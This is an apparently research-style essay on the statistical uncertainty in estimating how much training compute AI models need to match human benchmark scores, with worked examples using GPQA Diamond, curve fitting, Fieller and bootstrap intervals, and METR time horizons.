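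A ceiling of 92% is probably too low. In September 2026, the top model on Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard was Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, with 95.45% (189 of 198 questions). A model can still match the answer key on a faulty question, either by guessing or by having seen the question in its training data. The specialists in *FindTheFlaws* marked only seven questions (3.5%) as unreliable, which suggests a ceiling of about 96%. With the same steepest slope, that ceiling gives 1.19 OOMs, or a factor of 15.

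Another assumption, that Denain's 12 points per OOM is the curve's steepest slope, matters at least as much. That figure is the slope of a trend through actual models, which may lie on a flatter part of the curve. In Epoch AI's table of 2023 and 2024 models, most of those above 10²⁴ FLOP scored between 30% and 50%, although Denain's trend also includes newer models with higher scores. If 12 points per OOM is the slope at 40% accuracy, and the ceiling is 100%, then k is 1 and the curve steepens to almost 19 points per OOM at its midpoint. The gap between the two expert scores then shrinks to 0.71 OOM, or a factor of five.

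| Curve | Gap between 69.7% and 81.2% | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic, ceiling 100%, slope of 12 at 40% accuracy | 0.71 OOM | 5 |
| Straight line, slope of 12 | 0.96 OOM | 9 |
| Logistic, ceiling 100%, steepest slope of 12 | 1.10 OOMs | 13 |
| Logistic, ceiling 96%, steepest slope of 12 | 1.19 OOMs | 15 |
| Logistic, ceiling 92%, steepest slope of 12 | 1.33 OOMs | 21 |

"Roughly tenfold" is a fair summary of the table, but a more precise figure would need better evidence about the curve. Newer models can't provide much of that evidence. Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* calls GPQA "clearly saturated", and scores near the top of the scale are little help in estimating the slope at 70% or 80%.

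### Why the error is lopsided in compute

A human score is usually about as likely to be too high as too low, but the resulting error in the compute estimate is lopsided, for two reasons.

The logarithmic compute axis is one reason the range is asymmetric in FLOP. Suppose the accuracy curve is straight, rises 12 points per order of magnitude of compute, and crosses the human score at 10²⁶ FLOP. If the human score has a standard error of 6 points, one standard error moves the crossing by half an order of magnitude in either direction, so the range runs from 3.2 × 10²⁵ to 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The upper end is 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP above the estimate, and the lower end is 0.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP below it.

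This also makes the mean a poor summary of the possible values. If the errors in the human score follow a normal distribution, the median crossing compute in this example is still 10²⁶ FLOP, but the mean is 1.9 times as large because a few very high values pull it up. The median is a better summary, as is the mean of log₁₀ C.

The other reason is that the curve bends, which makes the error lopsided even in OOMs. Above the midpoint, the slope decreases as accuracy rises, so an upward error in the human score moves the crossing onto a flatter part of the curve, and a downward error moves it onto a steeper part. The next table shows how the crossing compute would change if the measured baseline were 80% and the true score were 10 points lower or higher.

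| Curve | True score is 70% | True score is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line, slope of 12 | divide by 6.8 | multiply by 6.8 |
| Logistic, ceiling 100%, steepest slope of 12 | divide by 8.9 | multiply by 22 |
| Logistic, ceiling 92%, steepest slope of 12 | divide by 13 | multiply by 540 |

In the last row, a true score of 90% is only 2 points below the ceiling, and the curve would never reach a true score of 92%.

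Developers may not be able to carry out training runs as large as these multiples imply. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, which also converts scores into compute, warns that very large values can be purely hypothetical. There isn't enough training data for a run many orders of magnitude larger than those of 2025, and using synthetic data instead would probably change how performance scales.

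Below the midpoint, the bend has the opposite effect. For a baseline of 35% on the logistic with a ceiling of 100%, the crossing compute is 5.7 times as large if the true score is 5 points higher, and smaller by a factor of 16 if it is 5 points lower. The decrease is larger because the curve is flatter near the chance floor. For groups that barely beat guessing, the greater risk is therefore overestimating the compute.

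### Five points near the top: Finnveden's 2023 update

The discussion of one forecast shows how much the last few points can matter. Finnveden added Google's PaLM to his GPT-3 extrapolation in 2022, then added results from PaLM-2 and OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023. He also replaced the older scaling laws behind his compute axis with the Chinchilla laws, newer formulas for getting the same performance from less compute. This change alone made his curves predict faster progress.

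In the comments on the post, one reader took the graphs to mean that models were less than 2 orders of magnitude (OOMs) from 95% performance. Someone replied that this reading came from the GPT-4 graph, which had only four benchmarks because OpenAI had published few comparable results. They preferred the graph of GPT-3 and PaLM, which had more than 20 benchmarks. On that graph, 90% looked about 1 OOM away and 95% about 3.

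On Finnveden's scale, going from 90% to 95% took about 2 orders of magnitude (OOMs) of compute, an average slope of 2.5 points per OOM. Setting the human baseline at 95% when it should have been 90% would therefore have made the compute estimate about 100 times too large. On GPQA Diamond, with a slope of 12 points per OOM, the same 5-point error would change the estimate by a factor of 2.6.

These are rough readings of a graph, but a logistic curve would flatten in the same way. Near the ceiling, the extra compute a model needs depends mainly on the proportion of the remaining distance it has to cover. On the GPQA Diamond logistic with a ceiling of 100%, going from 90% to 95% halves that distance and takes 1.20 OOMs. Going from 95% to 97.5% halves it again and takes another 1.14 OOMs, for only half as many points.

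### When the human score hardly matters

Errors in the human score matter less when the curve is steep. If a curve rises 50 points per OOM, a 10-point error shifts the compute estimate by only 0.2 OOM, or a factor of 1.6. The 11.5-point gap between the two expert scores would shift it by a factor of 1.7. A rough study with a handful of people could be good enough for such a benchmark.

Even on GPQA Diamond, the curve may be steeper than 12 points per OOM, depending on the models used to fit it. In a study of reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem step by step before answering, Epoch AI estimated how much more training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. It fitted a sigmoid to the scores of OpenAI's GPT series and found that the curve reached o1's score at about nine times GPT-4o's compute.

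OpenAI reports scores of 50.6% for GPT-4o and 77.3% for o1, a difference of 26.7 points. At 12 points per OOM, that difference corresponds to 2.2 OOMs, or a factor of about 170. For the factor to be nine, the curve would have to rise by an average of about 28 points per OOM. This slope is approximate because Epoch AI used its own test results. At that slope, the gap between the two expert scores corresponds to 0.41 OOM, or a factor of 2.6.

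Epoch AI calls its estimates highly uncertain, and those for Anthropic's Claude models ranged from 1 to 100 times. The comparison still shows that, with the same human data, the same 11.5 points can correspond to a factor of nine in training compute on one curve and less than three on another.

Even a curve with a steep middle flattens near its ceiling, so small errors in a human baseline there can change the crossing compute a lot. For example, a logistic with a floor of 25%, a ceiling of 100% and a steepest slope of 50 points per OOM has a slope of only 7.7 points per OOM at 97%, which is shallower than GPQA Diamond's 12. On this curve, a 2-point error in a baseline of 60% would change the crossing compute by about 10%. If the baseline is 97% and the true score is 99%, the estimated crossing compute is too low by a factor of 2.6.

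## Uncertainty in the fitted curve, and which curve is being crossed

A benchmark curve is also an estimate. Fitting it to a different set of models would change its height or slope somewhat, and the crossing would move even if the human score stayed the same.

### The variance of the crossing

Let x₀ be the true crossing on the log compute axis and h the true human score. Suppose the measured human score is too high by e, and the fitted curve is too high by u at x₀. If the local slope is β, the fitted curve's height at a small distance δ from x₀ is about h + u + βδ. The estimated crossing is where this height equals the measured human score:

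h + u + βδ = h + e, so δ = (e − u)/β

If u is zero, this is the error-over-slope rule again. The minus sign is there because a curve that is too high meets the human line too early. If the curve and the human score are too high by the same amount, the crossing doesn't move at all. Taking the variance of both sides gives

variance of the crossing = [variance of the human score + variance of the curve at x₀ − 2 × covariance] / β²

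The covariance measures how strongly the two errors tend to go in the same direction, and is zero if they are unrelated. The square root of the result is the standard error in OOMs.

For a straight line fitted to n models, the variance of the curve has a simple form:

variance of the curve at x₀ = s² (1/n + (x₀ − x̄)²/Sxx)

Here s is the scatter (the standard deviation of models around the line), x̄ is the models' average log compute, and Sxx is the sum of their squared distances from x̄. Greenwell and Schubert Kabban use the same expression in *investr*, their software for reading unknown values off a fitted line. The 1/n term is the uncertainty in the line's overall height. The other term comes from uncertainty in the slope, since an error in the slope matters little near the middle of the data and more farther away.

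Suppose 40 models have an average log compute of 25, with a standard deviation of 0.8, and an average accuracy of 50%. The fitted line rises 12 points per OOM, and the models scatter around it with a standard deviation of 8 points. The human baseline is 68%, with a standard error of 4 points. The line reaches the baseline at a log compute of 26.5, or 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The line's standard error is 1.3 points in the middle of the data, 2.7 points at the crossing, and 4.9 points at 1.5 OOMs beyond the crossing.

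At the crossing, the variance is 16 for the human score and 7.2 for the fitted line. Their sum is 23.2, so the combined standard error is 4.8 points. Dividing by the slope of 12 points per OOM gives a standard error of 0.40 OOM, or a factor of 2.5. The human score alone would give 0.33 OOM, or a factor of 2.2, so the line adds little uncertainty in this example. It would add more if the human baseline were further above the models' scores.

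### From parameter errors to compute

The same principle applies to an S-curve, which has more parameters than a line. *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (Nezhurina, Porian and colleagues, 2025) shows how to get the variance of any fitted curve from the errors in its parameters. The Jacobian, J, lists how much the predicted score changes when each parameter changes slightly. The matrix Cov(θ) contains the parameters' variances and covariances, which the fitting program estimates. The variance of the predicted score is JᵀCov(θ)J.

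They applied this to CLIP, a type of model that learns to match images with captions. They predicted that a CLIP model trained with 2.14 × 10²¹ FLOP would correctly classify 79.6% of photographs from the ImageNet collection, with a 95% interval from 78.8% to 80.4%. Another team had already trained such a model, and it scored 79.2%.

Dividing JᵀCov(θ)J by the squared slope gives the variance of the compute needed to reach a given score. The fitted parameters imply a slope of about 4.8 points per OOM here, so an uncertainty of 0.8 points either way becomes 0.17 OOM, or a factor of 1.5. If people scored exactly 79.6% on this test, the crossing compute would be between about 1.5 × 10²¹ and 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

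The curve's standard error is only about 0.4 points. If the human score had a standard error of 2 points, the two would combine to 2.04, so nearly all the uncertainty would come from the human score. The curve is this precise because one team trained the models on the same data and fitted the curve only to the best result at each level of compute. Curves fitted to results for language models from a dozen developers are much less precise.

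Crossings between two model curves are harder to locate. The researchers found that MaMMUT, another type of model, overtakes CLIP somewhere between 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ FLOP. Near that point, MaMMUT's fitted curve rises by about 13.5 points per OOM and CLIP's by about 11.3. The gap between them changes by only about 2 points per OOM, so a one-point error in either curve shifts the crossing by almost half an OOM.

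### Same questions, smaller error

The variance of the line in the 40-model example leaves out error from the choice of benchmark questions. If the questions happen to be easier than most of their kind, every model scores higher and the whole curve moves up. This shift doesn't show up in the scatter around the curve, because all the models answered the same questions.

With 198 questions whose difficulties have a standard deviation of 25 points, this adds 25²/198, or about 3.2, to the variance of the curve, which becomes 10.4. The human variance of 16 already includes a question term, which is also 3.2 if the people answered 198 questions. What happens next depends on which questions they answered:

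| Questions the people answered | Covariance | Standard error of the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| A different 198 | 0 | 0.43 OOM |
| The same 198, difficulty partly shared with models | 1.6 | 0.40 OOM |
| The same 198, difficulty fully shared with models | 3.2 | 0.37 OOM |

Easy questions raise both the human line and the curve, so the covariance is positive. In the last row, subtracting twice the covariance removes both question terms, leaving only the errors from sampling people and models. The middle row assumes a correlation of 0.5 between what people find hard and what models find hard. This is probably more realistic than the last row, since some questions that are hard for people are easy for a model whose training data included the answer.

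The reduction is modest here because 198 questions already average out most of the luck. With 20 questions, as in the MATH students' test, the question term would be about 31, nearly twice the entire human variance in this example, so giving models the same questions would make a large difference.

### The average model, one new model and the best models

The compute needed to match people can mean at least three things. The calculation so far estimates the compute at which a typical model matches the human score. In the example, this is 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, give or take a factor of 2.5.

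A developer planning a single training run faces more uncertainty, because its model may score above or below the curve. The scatter of 8 points adds 64 to the variance, for a total of 87. This raises the standard error to 9.3 points, or 0.78 OOM (a factor of 6). A model trained with the average crossing compute has an even chance of matching the human score. For a 90% chance, it would need roughly ten times as much compute.

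Greenwell and Schubert Kabban illustrate the difference with a field test for arsenic, calibrated on 32 water samples. When one new sample gives a reading of 3.0 micrograms per millilitre, the 90% interval for the true amount is 2.60 to 3.26. If 3.0 were the exact average of many readings, the interval would be about 2.87 to 2.99.

More data can't remove the scatter. *A Statistical Perspective on Inverse and Inverse Regression Problems* (2017) makes this point about inverse estimates in general, which never settle on the true value as long as the new observation is noisy. In its simulated example, the range of plausible values was no narrower after 100,000 observations. Testing thousands of models would locate the average curve almost perfectly, but the developer's model could still score 8 points away from it.

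The third question is how little compute could be enough, which depends on the models that score highest for their compute. If scores are normally distributed around the curve, 2% of models are more than 16.4 points above it. A curve drawn 16.4 points higher would reach the human score 1.37 OOMs earlier, at 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is less than a twentieth of the average crossing compute. Both estimates use the same data and the same people. A regulator worried about the first model to match experts would want the lower figure.

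### Estimating the frontier

With 40 models, fewer than one would be expected in the top 2%, so estimating this upper curve takes far more data. Zhang and colleagues used about 5,000 existing evaluations and tested another 2,400 openly available models, covering releases from 2022 to 2026. Most were versions that different people had made by further training a smaller number of base models. For each version, Zhang and colleagues counted only the compute used to train its base model.

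The researchers fitted a curve above about 98% of models by penalizing a model above the curve 49 times as heavily as one the same distance below it (weights of 0.98 and 0.02). The best score at each level of compute would be a less reliable guide, because the best of 500 models is usually better than the best of five, even if the models are no better on average. A single odd result can also set the maximum. One version of a small Llama model scored 83% on BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of reasoning tasks, while the next best version of the same model scored 36%.

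The researchers divided the leaderboard's models into four periods, from before mid-2024 to March 2025. They fitted the curve to models from one period and tested it on models from the next. The table gives their estimates for models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP. IFEval tests whether models follow instructions, MuSR tests reasoning in several steps, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU.

| Benchmark | Frontier accuracy at 10²⁴ FLOP | Did the curve hold in the next period? |
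|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 83% | Less well, mainly at first |
| BBH | 70% | Yes |
| MMLU-Pro | 56% | Yes |
| MATH Level 5 | 54% | No, later models exceeded it |
| MuSR | 54% | Yes |
| GPQA | 42% | Yes |

On the four stable benchmarks, the share of later models scoring below the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. The compute estimate from a frontier crossing on GPQA would therefore have stayed fairly accurate for the next few months, but the estimate from MATH Level 5 would soon have been too high.

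The doctoral student's 40% on MATH is below the Level 5 figure, so the best models matched it with less than 10²⁴ FLOP. But the GPQA figure is far below every published expert score.

The distance between typical and best models also varies by benchmark. Base models without further training were close to the frontier on MMLU-Pro but well below it on MATH Level 5 and IFEval, so the choice between an average and a frontier crossing matters more for the latter two.

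### Score on compute, or compute on score?

One can fit a straight line to the points by regressing score on compute, which minimizes the squared vertical distances between the points and the line, or by regressing compute on score, which minimizes the squared horizontal distances. Both methods give the same line if the points all lie exactly on it, but they give different lines when the data are noisy.

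The eight GPQA Diamond results listed earlier, from Llama 2-70B to Llama 3.1-405B, show how much the direction of the regression can matter. Regressing score on compute gives a slope of about 7 points per OOM, while regressing compute on score gives about 20. Both lines pass through the average of the data, at 38% accuracy and about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but the first reaches the 69.7% expert score at about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP and the second at about 2 × 10²⁶, a thousandfold difference. Eight models are far too few for a reliable estimate.

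The gap between the two crossings depends on the squared correlation, r². The second crossing is r² times as far from the average of the data as the first, measured in OOMs. For these eight models r² is about a third. If it were 0.9, the second distance would be only a tenth shorter than the first.

Statisticians have argued about the two methods for decades, mostly in connection with measuring instruments. Rivers and Boone (2014), in *A Dynamic Approach to Linear Statistical Calibration*, trace the first method, the "classical" estimator, to Eisenhart in 1939. He regressed the instrument's readings on known values and then solved for the unknown value. In 1967, Krutchkoff proposed the "inverse" estimator, which regresses the known values on the readings instead. In his simulations it always had the smaller average squared error.

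He also had a theoretical reason. The classical method divides by an estimated slope, which can by chance be very close to zero, and the resulting estimates are so extreme that the expected squared error is infinite. According to *A Statistical Perspective on Inverse and Inverse Regression Problems*, Williams replied in 1969 that the only unbiased estimator also has infinite variance, at least when both sets of readings are equally noisy and the sign of the slope is known. Williams recommended giving confidence limits instead of a single number.

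According to *On the Choice of Regression in Linear Calibration* (1970), the inverse method's advantage holds only in small samples and shrinks with several readings of the unknown. *Exact Mean Squared Error Comparisons* (1996) later proved that neither estimator is always better. Jensen and Ramirez (2013) still called the debate "long-standing but unresolved".

For human baselines, though, a good reason to prefer the classical method is that the inverse method pulls its estimates towards the average of the data. *A Model-Based Approach to Climate Reconstruction Using Tree-Ring Data* (2015) explains that this is why the inverse method has a smaller error than the classical method only when the unknown value is close to that average. Hoadley showed in 1970 that the inverse estimate is what a Bayesian would get by assuming in advance that the unknown value is probably near the middle of the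 existing data.

That assumption makes sense when guessing the compute of an undisclosed model, which is likely to resemble other models of its time. But people aren't a sample from the population of models, and nothing suggests that the compute needed to match them is close to what developers have already used. If experts score well above today's models, regressing compute on score will tend to underestimate the compute needed to match them.

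### How the formula moves the crossing

The delta-method variance assumes that the formula for the curve is right. We can see how much depends on this assumption by comparing three curves that all pass through Llama 3.1-405B's result (51% at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP) and have a slope of at most 12 points per OOM.

| Curve | Crossing at 69.7% | Crossing at 81.2% | Crossing at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1.4 × 10²⁷ | 1.2 × 10²⁸ | 6.8 × 10²⁸ |
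| Logistic, ceiling 100% | 1.5 × 10²⁷ | 1.9 × 10²⁸ | 3.1 × 10²⁹ |
| Logistic, ceiling 92% | 1.5 × 10²⁷ | 3.3 × 10²⁸ | 1.2 × 10³¹ |

The choice of formula hardly matters for the lower expert score. For the higher one, the compute estimates differ by a factor of 2.6, and for a baseline of 90% by a factor of about 175. Fitting each formula separately to real data would also change the slopes, so the actual differences could be larger or smaller.

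One can fix the logistic curve's ceiling in advance or let the fitting program estimate it. An error in the ceiling changes the curve's height in proportion to how far the curve has risen from floor to ceiling. Suppose the estimated ceiling is 100%, with a standard error of 4 points. At 60% accuracy, the curve is 47% of the way up, so its height has an extra standard error of 1.9 points, equivalent to 0.16 OOM of training compute at the local slope. At 90% accuracy, the curve is 87% of the way up, so the extra error is 3.5 points. Because the curve is also much flatter there, this is equivalent to about 0.63 OOM, or a factor of more than four in compute.

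Fixing the ceiling removes this term and gives a narrower interval, but the interval may then be in the wrong place. Nezhurina and colleagues tested this by fitting curves to smaller models and predicting the scores of larger ones. Their main formula had a limit below 100%, which they estimated from the data. The alternative let accuracy approach 100%. For the largest MaMMUT model, which scored 79.4%, the results were:

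| Formula | Prediction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated limit | 79.7% | 78.7% to 80.7% |
| No limit below 100% | 82.5% | 82.2% to 82.8% |

The second interval is less than a third as wide, and it misses by almost 3 points. At about 6 points per OOM, the prediction's 3.1-point error corresponds to half an OOM, or a factor of three in compute. An interval computed from parameter errors can't account for this error, because it only covers the curves that the chosen formula allows.

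Data at the other end of a curve can also cause problems. METR, an organization that measures what AI agents can do, examined this in March 2026 for its time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. METR estimates it by fitting a logistic curve to the model's success rate against the logarithm of task length and finding where the curve crosses 50%. Task length corresponds to compute here, and the fixed success rate corresponds to the human score.

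The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but real models occasionally fail them, and these failures make the fitted curve shallower everywhere. When METR changed the data so that Claude Opus 4.6, then the model with the longest horizon, succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

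The same thing could happen on GPQA Diamond, where a few models score far below chance. A logistic curve with a floor of 25% can't go low enough to match those scores, and reducing the error on them may distort the curve near the human score.

METR also tried about ten other ways of fitting the curve, including formulas that allow more failures on easy tasks and smooth curves with no fixed formula. For Opus 4.6, the reasonable fits gave estimates that differed by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and 2 for the 80% horizon. Estimates for most other models varied less. Opus 4.6 was close to the limit of what the tasks could measure, so the data constrained its curve less. Similarly, the data constrain a fitted curve less near a human baseline that is above most models' scores.

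A mistake in the fitting procedure had a similar effect. Until March 2026, METR's software included a penalty that made every curve slightly too shallow, and removing it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

One of the simplest versions, a logistic curve with the same slope for every model, best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit. Estimating a separate slope for each model added more noise than information. For a benchmark with few tested models, using a slope estimated from similar benchmarks might likewise improve the estimate, if their slopes are in fact alike.

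Which tasks were in the test mattered more than any of these choices. METR had about 230 tasks, and chance in selecting them was often enough by itself to create an uncertainty of a factor of two in each direction.

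## Building the interval, and when it has no upper end

Finding a crossing compute means running a regression backwards. The researcher knows the outcome, which is the human score, and wants the input, log₁₀ C. Statisticians call this calibration, or inverse estimation. Chemists use the same method to find how much of a substance is in a sample. They measure samples with known amounts, fit a line to the instrument's readings, and use the line to convert the new sample's reading into an amount.

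A 95% interval for the crossing should contain the true value in 95% of repeats of the whole study, with new people and new models. This percentage is the interval's coverage. Researchers usually build such intervals with the delta method, inversion, the bootstrap or Bayesian simulation. These methods give similar results if the slope of the curve is estimated precisely, but their results can be very different if it isn't.

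One example shows how they differ. Suppose the human score is 20 points above the models' average score, and a line fitted by least squares rises 12 points per OOM. The line passes through the average of the data, so the crossing is 20/12 = 1.67 OOMs above the models' average log compute, or 46 times as much compute. The 20-point gap has a standard error of 4, which combines the error in the human score with the error in the line's height at the average, and the slope has a standard error of 3. These two errors are uncorrelated, because the error in a least-squares line's height at the center of its data is uncorrelated with the error in its slope.

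### The delta method

The delta method takes three steps:

1. Divide the distance in points by the slope, which gives 1.67 OOMs.
2. Combine the relative errors of the two numbers to get a standard error: 1.67 × √((4/20)² + (3/12)²) = 0.53 OOM.
3. Go 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate.

The result is 0.62 to 2.71 OOMs above the average, or between 4 and 520 times the average compute.

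The delta method assumes that the curve is nearly straight across the whole interval and that the slope's error is small compared with the slope. It works very well when both are true. On the arsenic test described earlier, Greenwell and Schubert Kabban got the same interval, 2.60 to 3.26 micrograms per millilitre, from the delta method and from inversion. But the delta method always gives a finite, symmetric interval, even when the data don't justify one.

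Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, simulated several methods on data with known answers and recommends the delta method only if the standard error of the denominator, here the slope, is less than a third of its value. In the example, it is a quarter. If the true values were 20 points and 12 points per OOM, the delta interval would miss the true crossing in about 6% of repeats, close to the intended 5%. In nearly all of these misses, though, the true crossing would be above the interval, so the upper end would be too low in more than 5% of repeats instead of the expected 2.5%.

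### The inversion interval

The inversion interval contains every amount of compute at which the line and the human score are statistically compatible, meaning that they differ by no more than 1.96 standard errors. To find it, one tests each amount of compute as a possible crossing instead of starting from the estimate.

In the example, the line at r OOMs above the average is 12r points above the average score, so its gap to the human score is 20 − 12r points. The standard error of this gap is √(4² + (3r)²), which increases with r.

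| OOMs above average | Gap in points | Standard error of gap | Gap in standard errors | Compatible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 12.6 | 4.4 | 2.8 | No |
| 0.88 | 9.4 | 4.8 | 1.96 | Just |
| 1.67 | 0 | 6.4 | 0 | Yes |
| 2.71 | −12.6 | 9.1 | 1.4 | Yes |
| 3.50 | −22.0 | 11.2 | 1.96 | Just |

The inversion interval runs from 0.88 to 3.50 OOMs, or 8 to 3,200 times the average compute. Both ends are higher than the delta interval's, and the upper end is six times as high in FLOP.

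The interval extends further above the estimate than below it because the slope is in the denominator. If the true slope is one standard error higher than estimated, at 15, the crossing falls by 0.33 OOM, from 1.67 to 1.33. If it is one standard error lower, at 9, the crossing rises by 0.56 OOM, to 2.22.

For a straight line there is no need to test values one at a time. Edgar Fieller, a British statistician, solved the problem in the 1930s and 1940s. Setting the gap equal to z standard errors gives a quadratic equation, and its two solutions are

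[r ± (z/β) √((1 − g) SE²(distance) + r² SE²(slope))] / (1 − g)

where r is now the estimated crossing (1.67), β is the slope, z is 1.96, the distance is the 20 points, and

g = (z × SE(slope) / β)²

In the example, g is (1.96 × 3/12)² = 0.24. Dividing by 1 − g widens the interval and moves its center up. Setting g to zero gives the delta interval again.

Fieller's method is exact if the errors are normally distributed, because the true line and the true human score have the same height at the true crossing, so any measured gap there comes from error alone. The test therefore keeps the true crossing 95% of the time, wherever it is. Von Luxburg and Franz (2007), in *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios*, prove the result by drawing an ellipse of plausible values around the estimated denominator and numerator, then finding the steepest and shallowest lines from the origin that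 touch it.

The same test works for an S-curve, but a computer has to search for the endpoints, and the coverage is only approximate. On a graph, one draws the uncertainty band around the curve and finds where the horizontal line at the human score enters and leaves it. (This picture leaves out the error in the human score, which the test includes.)

*A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) builds 95% prediction intervals for models' benchmark scores, and nearly all of them contain the observed scores. Their width comes mainly from differences between individual models rather than from error in the fit. These intervals are therefore the right kind for predicting whether a particular new model will match people, but they are too wide for estimating the compute at which the typical model does.

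### When the slope could be zero

The next table keeps everything in the example the same except the standard error of the slope.

| Standard error of slope | g | Delta interval, OOMs | Inversion interval, OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.96 to 2.37 | 0.99 to 2.43 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.82 to 2.52 | 0.94 to 2.79 |
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.62 to 2.71 | 0.88 to 3.50 |
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.40 to 2.94 | 0.82 to 4.99 |
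| 5 | 0.67 | 0.16 to 3.18 | 0.76 to 9.24 |
| 6 | 0.96 | −0.09 to 3.43 | 0.71 to 83 |
| 7 | 1.31 | −0.35 to 3.68 | 0.66 upwards, with no upper end |

When g reaches 1, the inversion interval no longer has an upper end. This happens when the slope is exactly 1.96 standard errors from zero, so its 95% interval just includes zero.

The interval should have no upper end when the slope could be zero, because the line could then be flat, and a flat line 20 points below the human score never reaches it. A finite upper limit would exclude that possibility even though the data don't. Gleser and Hwang (1987), in *The Nonexistence of 100(1-α)% Confidence Sets of Finite Expected Diameter*, proved that no interval for an inverse regression can have both a guaranteed positive coverage and a finite average length. Franz explains that if a method can never produce an unbounded interval, its real coverage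 can be arbitrarily far below the stated 95%.

Economists have the same difficulty when they estimate effects from weak data. *Some impossibility theorems* (1997) shows that some of their standard intervals have zero coverage, and that the bootstrap can't fix this.

An interval with no upper end can still be informative. In the last row of the table, the lower end is 0.66 OOM above the models' average compute, which rules out matching people at that average. The delta interval in the same row, though it looks more precise, includes values less than half the average compute, where the line is even further below the human score.

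The last row omits part of Fieller's set, which also includes all values more than 11.5 OOMs below the average. Those values come from falling lines, on which models with less compute score higher. Von Luxburg and Franz call sets with only one open end implausible, because they imply a certainty about the sign of the slope that the data don't support. For benchmark curves, we can reasonably assume that the slope is positive, because more compute has raised scores on many other tests. But anyone who drops the lower values for that reason should say so.

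If the human score is also close to the models' average, the data may be compatible with every amount of compute. This happens, for example, when the slope is 12, the standard error is 7 and the human score is only 3 points above the average.

Greenwell and Schubert Kabban show what their software reports when a line is too flat. In one example, it reports that the line is "not well determined" and gives two half-infinite intervals, one below −282 and the other above 393. In another, it gives an estimate of −97.6 with an interval from minus infinity to infinity. The software prints this estimate to four decimal places, even though the interval excludes no value.

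The eight GPQA Diamond results from Llama 2-70B to Llama 3.1-405B have the same problem. Regressing score on compute gives a slope of 6.8 points per OOM with a standard error of 4.0. With so few models, the multiplier from the t-distribution is 2.45 instead of 1.96, so g is about 2.1. If the 69.7% expert score has a standard error of 3.3 points, the inversion interval, without the piece for falling lines, starts at about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and has no upper end. The delta method gives an interval from 3 × 10²² to 2 × 10³⁶ FLOP. Its lower end is below the compute of every model in the table, even though none of them scored above 51%.

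Different methods can give very different upper limits even when g is slightly below 1. Franz recalculated the limits for ratios from a published experiment. For one ratio, whose denominator was only just significantly different from zero, Fieller's upper limit was 498, while every other method gave less than 10.

### The bootstrap, and a human score held fixed

The bootstrap replaces formulas with repetition. For a crossing compute, it could work like this:

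1. Draw models at random from the original list, with replacement, until the new list is as long as the old one.
2. Refit the curve to the new list.
3. Draw people in the same way and recalculate the human score. If the study published only an average and a standard error, draw a score from a distribution with those values.
4. Find where the new curve reaches the new human score.
5. Repeat thousands of times, sort the crossings, and take the values that cut off the lowest and highest 2.5%.

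This assumes that the original models and people are a fair sample and that the draws are independent. If several models share a base model, one should draw them as a group. METR does something similar for its time horizons, drawing families of tasks, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task.

A bootstrap interval does not have to be symmetric around the estimate. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The upper end is 4.2 times the estimate, and the estimate is 2.7 times the lower end. Both ratios are larger than the factor of two that was usual for earlier models.

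Step 3 is easy to leave out. Greenwell and Schubert Kabban demonstrate the error with data on nasturtium, a garden plant. Researchers grew plants at seven known concentrations of a farm chemical, six plants at each, and weighed them after three weeks. Plants in three new soil samples, which all had the same unknown concentration, weighed 309, 296 and 419 milligrams. The best estimate of that concentration, using an S-shaped curve, was 2.26.

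| Method | 95% interval | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Delta | 1.69 to 2.84 | 1.15 |
| Inversion | 1.77 to 2.97 | 1.20 |
| Bootstrap, new weights held fixed | 2.04 to 2.52 | 0.48 |
| Bootstrap, new weights also redrawn | 1.82 to 2.95 | 1.13 |

The third method gives a much narrower interval than the others because it ignores the uncertainty in the plants' average weight. It refits the curve 9,999 times but always reads off the concentration at the same average, 341 milligrams, even though three other plants would have had a different one. Greenwell and Schubert Kabban call this approach "ultimately wrong". Their correction adds random scatter to the new weights each time, which more than doubles the interval's width.

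A researcher who refits a benchmark curve thousands of times but always reads it at 69.7% makes the same mistake of treating the human score as exact. The resulting interval accounts for uncertainty from the choice of models but not from the choice of people. In the earlier example with 40 models and a human score of 68%, the inversion interval runs from about 6 × 10²⁵ to 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP, a 44-fold range. Treating the 68% as exact narrows the interval to 1.4 × 10²⁶ to 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, a ninefold range.

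METR's intervals have a similar gap. They treat the time each task takes a person as known, although it comes from a few timed attempts or a researcher's estimate. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) finds that 80% of individual attempts are within about a factor of three of the true task length, and 80% of the estimates are within a factor of four. Accounting for this noise would widen the intervals, and one rough correction suggests it would also shorten the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though anything from zero to 60% is possible.

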